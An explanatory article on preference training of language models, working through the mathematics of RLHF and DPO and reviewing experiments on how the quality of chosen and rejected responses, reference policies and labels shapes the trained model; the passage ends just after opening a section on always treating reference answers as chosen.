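# How flawed reference responses, reference policies and reward labels distort preference optimisation

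## What do preference-training methods assume about their data?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The best-known, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, now known as DPO, that drops the scoring model and trains the language model on the judgements themselves. Both methods assume that their inputs are good, which is easy to miss without looking at the equations.

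### Imitation first, comparison second

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model with no further training. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model answered George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

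Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first repair. Developers collect prompts together with responses that they would like the model to give, and raise the probability of those responses. Write π(y) for the probability that a model gives response y. (Everything here depends on the prompt as well; the notation leaves the prompt out.) The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log π(y), averaged over the demonstrations.

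*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the demonstrations used in this loss are "high-quality". They need to be, because no term in the formula separates good demonstrations from bad ones, so a model trained this way learns to imitate a bad answer as faithfully as a good one.

Comparisons seem to relax that demand. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, many people who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can tell which of two summaries is clearer. In the original recipe, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and human raters pick one.

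Lambert describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Preference training mainly teaches style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. He notes that it often relies on noisier data than instruction tuning does, and on a reward model that is only a proxy for the true objective.

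### Rewards, and the price of departing from a reference policy

A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r(y). To fit one to raters' choices, researchers need a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With y_w for the chosen response (the "winner") and y_l for the rejected one (the "loser"), it reads

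P(raters prefer y_w to y_l) = e^r(y_w) / (e^r(y_w) + e^r(y_l)) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the pairs.

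In the next stage the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, learns to produce responses with high reward. The objective is to maximise

(average of r(y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, which stays fixed while π trains. It is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which π starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets the penalty per unit of KL. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

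This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses.

The proof starts by moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]. Dividing the denominator by Z makes it sum to one and gives the distribution π_opt. The objective then equals −β · [KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z]. Since Z does not depend on π, training can raise the objective only by shrinking the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt.

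The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

### Two responses in numbers

Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, a good one, A, and a poor one, B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so raters pick A 73% of the time.

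Under the reference policy, the odds of A against B are 0.25. The closed form multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, the odds become 1.85, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 65%. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.7, the odds become 0.68, and the probability of A is about 40%.

In the second result, the trained model still produces the poor response more often than the good one, even though the rewards are correct and the optimisation is perfect. This happens because answering A 40% of the time maximises the objective. When β = 1 and the rewards for A and B are 1 and 0, a policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1 and a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.20. The 40% policy has an expected reward of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 0.30, the highest possible.

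A second way of writing the same solution is handy for following what happens to a pair. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum as

optimal margin = reference margin + (r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

In the example, the reference margin is log 0.25, or −1.39. Adding the reward difference divided by β gives a total margin of −1.39 + 2 = 0.61 when β = 0.5, and −1.39 + 1 = −0.39 when β = 1. The total changes sign at β ≈ 0.72, and above that value the reference margin outweighs the raters' preference.

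These are toy figures. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and their log-probabilities are summed over those tokens, so the reference margin of a real pair can be far from zero in either direction. Practitioners also tend to set β lower. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the developers of two well-known open models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, both used 0.1. With β at 0.1, A would get more than 99.9% in the example.

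### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO runs the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it, which would be of little use if anyone had to compute Z, a sum over every text the model could conceivably write. Nobody does. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z, being the same for both responses, cancels. The chance that raters prefer y_w is then a formula in two policies, with no reward model anywhere. The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the policy in training, π, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible:

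DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ), averaged over the pairs.

The implicit reward of a response y is r̂(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference policy. The expression inside σ can be regrouped as β × (trained margin − reference margin), so DPO's loss on a pair depends only on how far training has moved the margin from its reference value.

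The same fact shows up in the gradient. For each pair, a training step moves the model's parameters along

β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and 0 when the chosen response has the much higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

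At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The A/B pair, where the model gives the wrong response four times the probability of the right one, therefore gets the same weight as a pair the model already ranks correctly.

### Many labels or one

Where the DPO loss reaches its minimum depends on how many labels each pair has.

If a thousand raters each compare A with B, about 731 choose A and 269 choose B, so the dataset contains the same two texts in both orders. The copies with A chosen push the margin up, and the copies with B chosen push it down. As A's implicit reward rises relative to B's, the weight on the first group shrinks and the weight on the second grows. The two effects cancel when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, since 731 copies at a weight of 0.269 balance 269 copies at a weight of 0.731. The margin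 has then risen by 1/β, and for β = 0.5 A's probability is 65%, which matches the closed form.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general rule. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, then

π_opt(y_w)/π_opt(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

In the example, α/(1 − α) is 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, which is e raised to the reward difference of 1. In this setting, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, provided that the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences.

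If only one rater compares A with B, and picks A, the reverse order never appears in the data, so nothing pushes the margin back down. With β = 0.5, the loss on the pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 when A reaches 65%, 0.05 at 99% and 0.016 at 99.9%. It approaches zero only as the probability of B relative to A approaches zero, so no finite margin minimises it.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, assuming a model with a separate free parameter for each response. The result holds for every positive β, so a stronger penalty can slow the approach to this outcome but not prevent it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by considering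 small samples. With only a few labels, a response that is truly preferred 80% of the time can easily appear to be preferred 100% of the time, and the best policy for those labels then gives the rejected response zero probability, however strong the penalty.

In the example, the preference for A is 73%, so a lone rater picks B 27% of the time. When that happens, the same process drives out A, the good response, even though nobody has made a labelling error in the ordinary sense.

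The single-label case is much closer to ordinary practice than the unanimous one. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the vast majority of preference datasets either used one rater per pair or published only the aggregated verdict, which doesn't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous panel. They also warn against conflating the two cases. If every rater would prefer A, an infinite ratio is the correct optimum. A single recorded choice of A is a poor estimate of the share of raters who would prefer it, and the remedy is to collect more labels.

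The theorem describes minima, and developers usually stop training well short of one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a restraint that is still available. Real models also share parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs may partly substitute for repeated labels on the same pair. However, Fisch and colleagues observe that models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs to fit, and they expect the problem to appear with typical datasets unless training includes some further restraint. It seems that the final margin of a DPO model depends on when training stopped as well as on β, and that unbounded margins can do harm even when every label is right.

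The same infinity arises earlier in RLHF, when the reward model is trained, because fitting one-sided labels perfectly would require an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits these labels, partly because developers regularise it, so rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

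### Where quality enters the equations

Preference training produces a good model only if the labels or rewards, the reference policy and the response texts are all good. Each enters the training at a different point.

Labels decide which response is y_w and which is y_l, so they set the direction of every DPO step. With many raters, they also determine α, and through it the size of the final margin. In RLHF, labels affect the policy through the learned reward, which is divided by β and then exponentiated. Errors in the reward therefore have a larger effect as β shrinks and the penalty weakens. If a reward model overrates B by 0.5, the odds of B against A are 1.6 times too high at β = 1 and 2.7 times too high at β = 0.5.

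The reference policy, π_ref, enters RLHF through the KL penalty, and DPO as the reference margin from which the loss measures movement. The closed form in DPO's derivation is valid whether π_ref is good or bad. The decision to penalise departures from π_ref, however, assumes that staying close to it is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may limit performance, because the reference policy is typically the model that training is supposed to improve.

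Researchers use the word "reference" for both texts and policies. A reference response is a text taken as a standard of quality, such as a human translation or a model answer. A reference policy is a probability distribution over every possible response, including bad ones. It serves as an anchor, and its output is not assumed to be exemplary. In the example, an expert's copy of A would be a reference response, while the 20/80 split is the reference policy. Liu and colleagues use both senses on the first page of their paper, where a "gold reference" is a text for the model to imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

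When the model that generated a preference dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues build the reference policy, π_ref, by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses, y_w. Any weakness in those responses then affects training twice, because they appear in the loss and also shape π_ref.

Supervised fine-tuning openly assumes that its texts deserve imitation. The assumption is harder to spot in preference training, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Two excellent answers whose rewards differ by 1 therefore give the same label probabilities and the same loss as two terrible answers whose rewards differ by 1, and in both cases the DPO step is towards the chosen answer. The label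 "chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. How good the responses are in absolute terms depends on which texts the dataset's creators included, and Pan and colleagues argue that DPO has no direct signal for raising the probability of an excellent response that appears in none of the pairs.

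## What does DPO learn when the chosen responses are mediocre?

Because DPO learns only from comparisons, it will train as usual on half-correct chosen responses paired with worse ones. Pan and colleagues argue that the trained model can then be little better than the chosen responses. However, their formula for the optimum supports that conclusion only when β is high, and later experiments have improved strong models by training them on pairs of weak responses.

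### The optimum as a ratio of two sources

Fix a prompt. Let π_w(y) be the proportion of chosen responses that consist of the text y, and π_l(y) the same proportion among the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues assume that each pair combines independent draws from these two distributions. They prove that the DPO loss is then lowest at

π_DPO(y) = π_ref(y) · [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

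The rule for pairs with many labels gives a quick derivation. Take any two texts, a and b. Under independence, the pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse pair with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). When the two texts meet, the odds that a is the chosen one are therefore

[π_w(a)/π_l(a)] / [π_w(b)/π_l(b)].

DPO's loss on those two texts is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by the logarithm of these odds. This holds for every pair of texts if each text y has an implicit reward of log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)], plus any constant shared by all texts. Substituting the definition of implicit reward then gives the formula.

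This argument does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the result holds whether or not raters follow it. In the formula, log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] replaces the reward in the closed form for RLHF. This term is high for a text that is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Usually, though, one model writes both responses and a rater picks the better one. Suppose the model gives good answers 30% of the time and the rater always recognises a good answer. Good answers then make up 51% of the chosen responses and 9% of the rejected ones. If the two groups were independent, a poor answer would be chosen over a good one in about 4% of pairs, and those pairs would keep the margin finite. The actual dataset has no such pairs, so the margin has no finite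 optimum at any β.

The formula's ratio is also meaningful only if each text appears often enough in both groups, and most texts in a real dataset appear only once. It's safer to apply the formula to broad kinds of response, such as correct and incorrect answers, and to treat the result as an indication of the direction in which training pushes the model.

### Is chosen quality a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that DPO is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the chosen responses". In their example, β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, so π_l cancels π_ref and the optimum is exactly π_w, the distribution of chosen responses.

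With a low β, DPO can train a model that gives good answers far more often than the chosen responses do. Suppose that 30% of the reference policy's answers, 30% of the rejected responses and 50% of the chosen responses are good, and that the sources differ only in how often they give good answers. The ratio of an answer's probability among the chosen responses to its probability among the rejected ones is then 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, for every good answer and 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for every poor one. The first ratio is 2.33 times the second, so DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of a good answer, which are 0.43, by 2.33^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds become 1, and 50% of the trained model's answers are good, as in the chosen data. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 4,800, and more than 99.9% of its answers are good.

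The first row below gives this case. The other two rows keep the same reference policy, which is 30% good, and change the data.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% good | 30% good | 50% good | 99.95% good |
| 20% good | 10% good | 49% good | 99.9% good |
| 50% good | 60% good | 22% good | 0.7% good |

In the second row, the chosen responses are worse than what the reference policy already produces, yet the optimum still improves on that policy, even at β = 1. In the third row, the chosen responses are much better than the reference policy's, but the rejected ones are better still, so training makes good answers less likely. At low β, whether training improves the policy depends almost entirely on whether the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones. Low values are normal, and Pan and colleagues used 0.1 in their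 experiments.

DPO still does not turn every mediocre dataset into a near-perfect model. The formula changes how often the model gives each kind of answer the reference policy can already produce, so a "good" answer is no better after training than before. Developers also stop training long before the optimum. The exponent applies to every feature that is more common among the chosen responses, including length and formatting, whether or not anyone wanted more of it.

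### Excellent responses that appear in no pair

Coverage is another reason to want good chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response appears in no pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each response independently. Even then, the result is only approximate, because probabilities have to sum to one. If a chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one loses, the total probability of the other responses must fall by the difference.

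More seriously, the theorem ignores generalisation. Similar responses share most of the network's parameters, so a step that favours one usually affects the others. Kim and colleagues observed this after one gradient step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the theory predicts, and the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely.

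Kim and colleagues show that the DPO loss determines only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the pairs. This is still a concern because a policy can keep those ratios, and have an equally low loss, while giving all of these responses together a small share of the probability and spreading the rest over any other responses.

Again ignoring generalisation, they also find that a response that does appear in the data gains probability when it beats its opponents there more often than the current model's implicit rewards predict. A mediocre response can therefore gain probability if its opponents are bad enough.

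### Experiments that vary the quality of each side

Pan and colleagues tested the effects of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then built datasets that each paired responses of one rank with responses of another.

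The models below were trained on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
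| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected responses moves the score by about 3 points, while changing the chosen ones moves it by almost 11. The gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses, as measured by the reward model, cannot explain this, because it varies more when the rejected responses change (from 2.3 to 7.6) than when the chosen ones do (from 3.6 to 7.6).

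The pattern was similar on a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, where scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when the rejected responses were varied and from 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen ones were. Other benchmarks give weaker support. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four UltraFeedback datasets with worst-ranked rejected responses scored 79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4 as the chosen responses improved. These figures do not support Pan and colleagues' claim that the improvement is universal across benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, every Open Assistant dataset lowered the model's score from its starting value of 74.3, and the low-over-worst pairs lowered it most, to 66.5.

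A further experiment held the average gap roughly constant. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the average reward of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the score from 21.3 to 28.4. Because the gap stayed roughly constant, the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones in both comparisons.

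The cleanest test of the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept the chosen ones identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Making the rejected response worse seems to help little once the chosen one is clearly better. This is consistent with the formula, because two sets of rejected responses that differ only in kinds of text rare among the chosen responses give similar ratios for all other text.

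Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs with new ones, each pairing the original chosen response with the best of eight samples from the model being trained. They used a reward model to label one of the two as chosen. With high-quality chosen responses, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. With lower-quality ones, it rose from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. This second gain may be even smaller, because the 25.8 baseline is the low tier's score, while the chosen responses have the average reward of the medium tier, which scored 26.7.

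Kim and colleagues tried to improve the chosen responses themselves, using the same starting model and UltraFeedback prompts. They sampled several answers from the starting model and used the one with the highest reward-model score as the new chosen response. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. They then repeated the procedure, sampling from the improved model and continuing training from it. The second model won 52.1% of comparisons with the first and 58.6% with the model trained on the original pairs. The gains are modest, and the second round does not separate the effect of better data from that of more training.

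Their mathematical analysis suggests why such gains might shrink. In a simplified model with a single correct numerical answer, choosing the best of many samples makes each pair more informative than two ordinary samples when the policy is far from that answer, but less informative when the policy is already close.

### Discarding pairs that the model has outgrown

If weak chosen responses hold DPO back, one remedy is to remove them. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) tried this on small open language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

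Their first experiments used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. A public "gold" reward model stood in for true quality, labelling the pairs and scoring the final models. For the low-quality dataset, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold reward became the chosen response. For the high-quality dataset, it wrote 16, the best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected response. A mixed dataset took half its prompts from each.

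With the 160M model, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data. RLHF based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did about equally well on both, although overall it was only comparable to DPO. A plausible reason is that in RLHF the policy learns from its own samples, so a poor chosen response never becomes a direct target.

The high-quality and low-quality datasets differ in the gap between chosen and rejected responses as well as in the quality of the chosen responses. For the 160M model, the average gap in gold reward was 1.84 in the high-quality dataset and 1.03 in the low-quality one. Either difference could explain DPO's losses on mixed data.

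Filtered DPO works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the preference pairs.
2. Before each pass through the data, have the current language model answer every remaining prompt.
3. Permanently discard a pair if the reward model scores the new answer above the pair's chosen response.
4. Run DPO on the remaining pairs for one pass, then return to step 2.

The standard for staying in the dataset rises as the model improves. The dataset shrinks with each pass, so Morimura and colleagues could run twice as many passes as ordinary DPO in slightly less time.

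With the 1.4B model, filtered DPO on mixed data performed about as well as ordinary DPO on high-quality data. The 160M model gave similar results. Filtering even helped on the low-quality dataset alone, by 4.1% with a standard error of 1.9%. Requiring a new answer to beat the chosen response by a margin before dropping the pair generally made the results worse.

The 2.8B experiments used Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. Morimura and colleagues treated the original responses as high quality and mixed them with samples from the fine-tuned model. The table gives gold reward, with the starting model at zero, and how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

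| Dataset | Original responses | Gold reward, DPO → filtered | Win rate, DPO → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 1.42 → 1.94 | 54.3% → 62.8% |
| Harmless | 25% | 2.66 → 3.20 | 89.1% → 94.4% |
| Helpful | 50% | 1.72 → 1.85 | 57.5% → 60.2% |
| Harmless | 50% | 2.74 → 3.23 | 85.6% → 95.5% |

Two human annotators compared outputs on 50 prompts from each dataset without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred filtered DPO in 66% of judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Ordinary DPO also improved on the starting model in every row, so mixed-quality data only reduced the benefit of training.

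### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the kind of pair that filtered DPO discards. They propose that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair (the "delta") can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained a 3B and an 8B Llama model on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs containing those same responses raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

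Geng and colleagues made the mechanism easier to see with a cruder experiment, in which they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. DPO with the pairs reversed produced an average of 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings produced 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

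No response in those pairs had more than three headings, but the model learned to prefer more headings and used far more than three. Under the coverage theorem, training would have left longer lists of headings unaffected, and if the chosen responses had set a ceiling, the model would have stopped at three. The extra headings would be an improvement if the number of headings measured quality, but the resulting writing style is useless. Extrapolation amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether good or bad.

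The gains are smaller when the chosen and rejected responses differ in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller 3B model from the same family, so no chosen response was better than what it could already produce. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

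The largest test, which covered 11 benchmarks, started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used. Its developers had built their preference data from strong models' responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5B version. GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the developers' data.

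| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Developers' data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The Qwen 1.5B model scores only 45.8 on these benchmarks, 11.4 points below the model it helped to train. The method also worked without careful labelling of the pairs. GPT-4o agreed that the 3B model's response was better than the 1.5B model's in only 80.5% of cases. On a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B SFT, the method raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using the developers' own data.

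To find the limits, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points in GPT-4o's ratings, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped up to roughly the level of the starting model, but improvements beyond that added little. The 1.5B model's responses gave smaller gains than their rating gap would predict, probably because they were far below the starting model's level. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the starting model, and it helped more when they were better. Even fine-tuning on the 72B model's responses gave smaller gains than DPO with the 3B model's, though the starting model, Tülu, had already been fine-tuned on strong responses and may have had little left to gain from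 more.

Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Each update moves the student's parameters along the difference between the teachers' normalised parameter vectors. That difference points partly towards the correct parameters, because the stronger teacher is closer to them. It also includes both teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are rarely aligned with the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

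The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be very small. If the errors of all three classifiers are uncorrelated, stopping the update at the best point takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Continuing indefinitely leaves it at about 57%, below both teachers. The proof explains how two weak sources can provide a useful direction for the update, but the large gains in language models need further explanation.

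### Does the rejected response dominate?

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) emphasise the rejected response, which seems to contradict the experiments of Pan and colleagues. They point out that the DPO loss on a pair approaches zero whenever the rejected response's probability does, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, both probabilities fell, and the rejected one fell faster.

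Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded DPO, replaces π(y_l) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l). The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so once the rejected response's probability is near zero, the loss can fall much further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. If the model trains on one pair and the loss falls steadily, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. At λ = 0.5, the total IFEval score rose from 25.25 with DPO to 27.15 for the 0.5B model, and from 72.73 to 74.28 for a 7B model. They ran each configuration once, so these gains could be partly due to chance.

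Morimura and colleagues make an argument that looks like the opposite of this one but is compatible with it. They calculate that a DPO step changes the chosen response's probability π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as much as the rejected one's, if the two gradients are equally large and nearly orthogonal. The arguments are compatible because DPO's loss treats the two log-probabilities symmetrically. Suppose the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one. If both log-probabilities move by the same amount, the chosen response's probability changes ten times as much. But taking a small amount of probability from the rejected response lowers the loss ten times as much as giving the same amount to the chosen one.

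Neither calculation shows how good the rejected response should be. Cho and colleagues study how its probability affects the loss, while Pan and colleagues vary its quality. The rejected response's term can dominate the loss even when replacing one bad response with another makes little difference to the trained model.

### Fitting the results together

Much of the dispute about the quality of chosen responses arises because studies make different comparisons. Pan and colleagues mainly compare preference datasets with each other, and find that better chosen responses give better results. Geng and colleagues ask whether training on weak pairs improves the starting model. The experiments agree that it does. For example, the low-over-worst UltraFeedback pairs raised the starting model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8.

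How much the chosen responses matter also depends on the benchmark. Among the three weak datasets in the Tülu experiment, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the 11-benchmark average ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. Pan and colleagues also found their largest effects on AlpacaEval. Stronger chosen responses may mainly improve the qualities that a judge of open-ended answers notices, with less effect on knowledge or arithmetic.

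Results differ on where the gains stop. Geng and colleagues found that gains levelled off once the chosen responses matched the starting model's in quality. In the UltraFeedback experiment, AlpacaEval scores still rose from 30.9 to 36.5 between the "high" and "best" ranks. One possible reason is that a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all of them. Selection by a reward model may favour features that AlpacaEval's judge also scores highly.

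The formula for the optimum fits both sets of results. With β at 0.1, a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can train the model to produce much better responses than the chosen ones. The quality of the chosen responses limits the model's quality in narrower conditions, such as when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy. Pan and colleagues show that DPO also comes close to imitating the chosen responses when the rejected ones are sampled from the model during training.

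Filtered DPO is harder to reconcile with the Tülu result, because its rule would discard many of the pairs that helped Tülu. The two approaches have not been compared under the same conditions. In the low-quality AlpacaFarm data, both responses came from the same small model, so a weak chosen response was often only slightly better than the rejected one. Discarding such pairs may have removed small quality gaps as much as low-quality responses. The Tülu experiment paired responses from models of different sizes, which gave a more consistent difference in quality. Testing a filter that keeps weak chosen responses when the rejected ones are clearly worse would help show whether filtering works by removing small gaps or low-quality responses.

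DPO can fail even with excellent data, and this result is the hardest to reconcile with all of these accounts. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72B Qwen model with those from the 32B or 14B version, DPO left Tülu worse than before. The chosen responses were the best available and, on average, better than the rejected ones, but both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are far better than the model's own, lowering their probability teaches the model to avoid good behaviour. If so, training on the same pairs with a loss that protects the chosen response's probability, such as Bounded DPO, should prevent the damage.

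## What happens when a reference answer is always counted as the better one?

Judging which response in each preference pair is better costs money. Developers who already have a supervised fine-tuning dataset can avoid this expense by having the model in training answer each prompt, then labelling the dataset's answer "chosen" and the model's answer "rejected" without comparing them. If the model's answer is actually better, the label is wrong and training pushes the model away from the better answer. The loss doesn't reveal this error, because it is computed the same way whether or not the label is correct.

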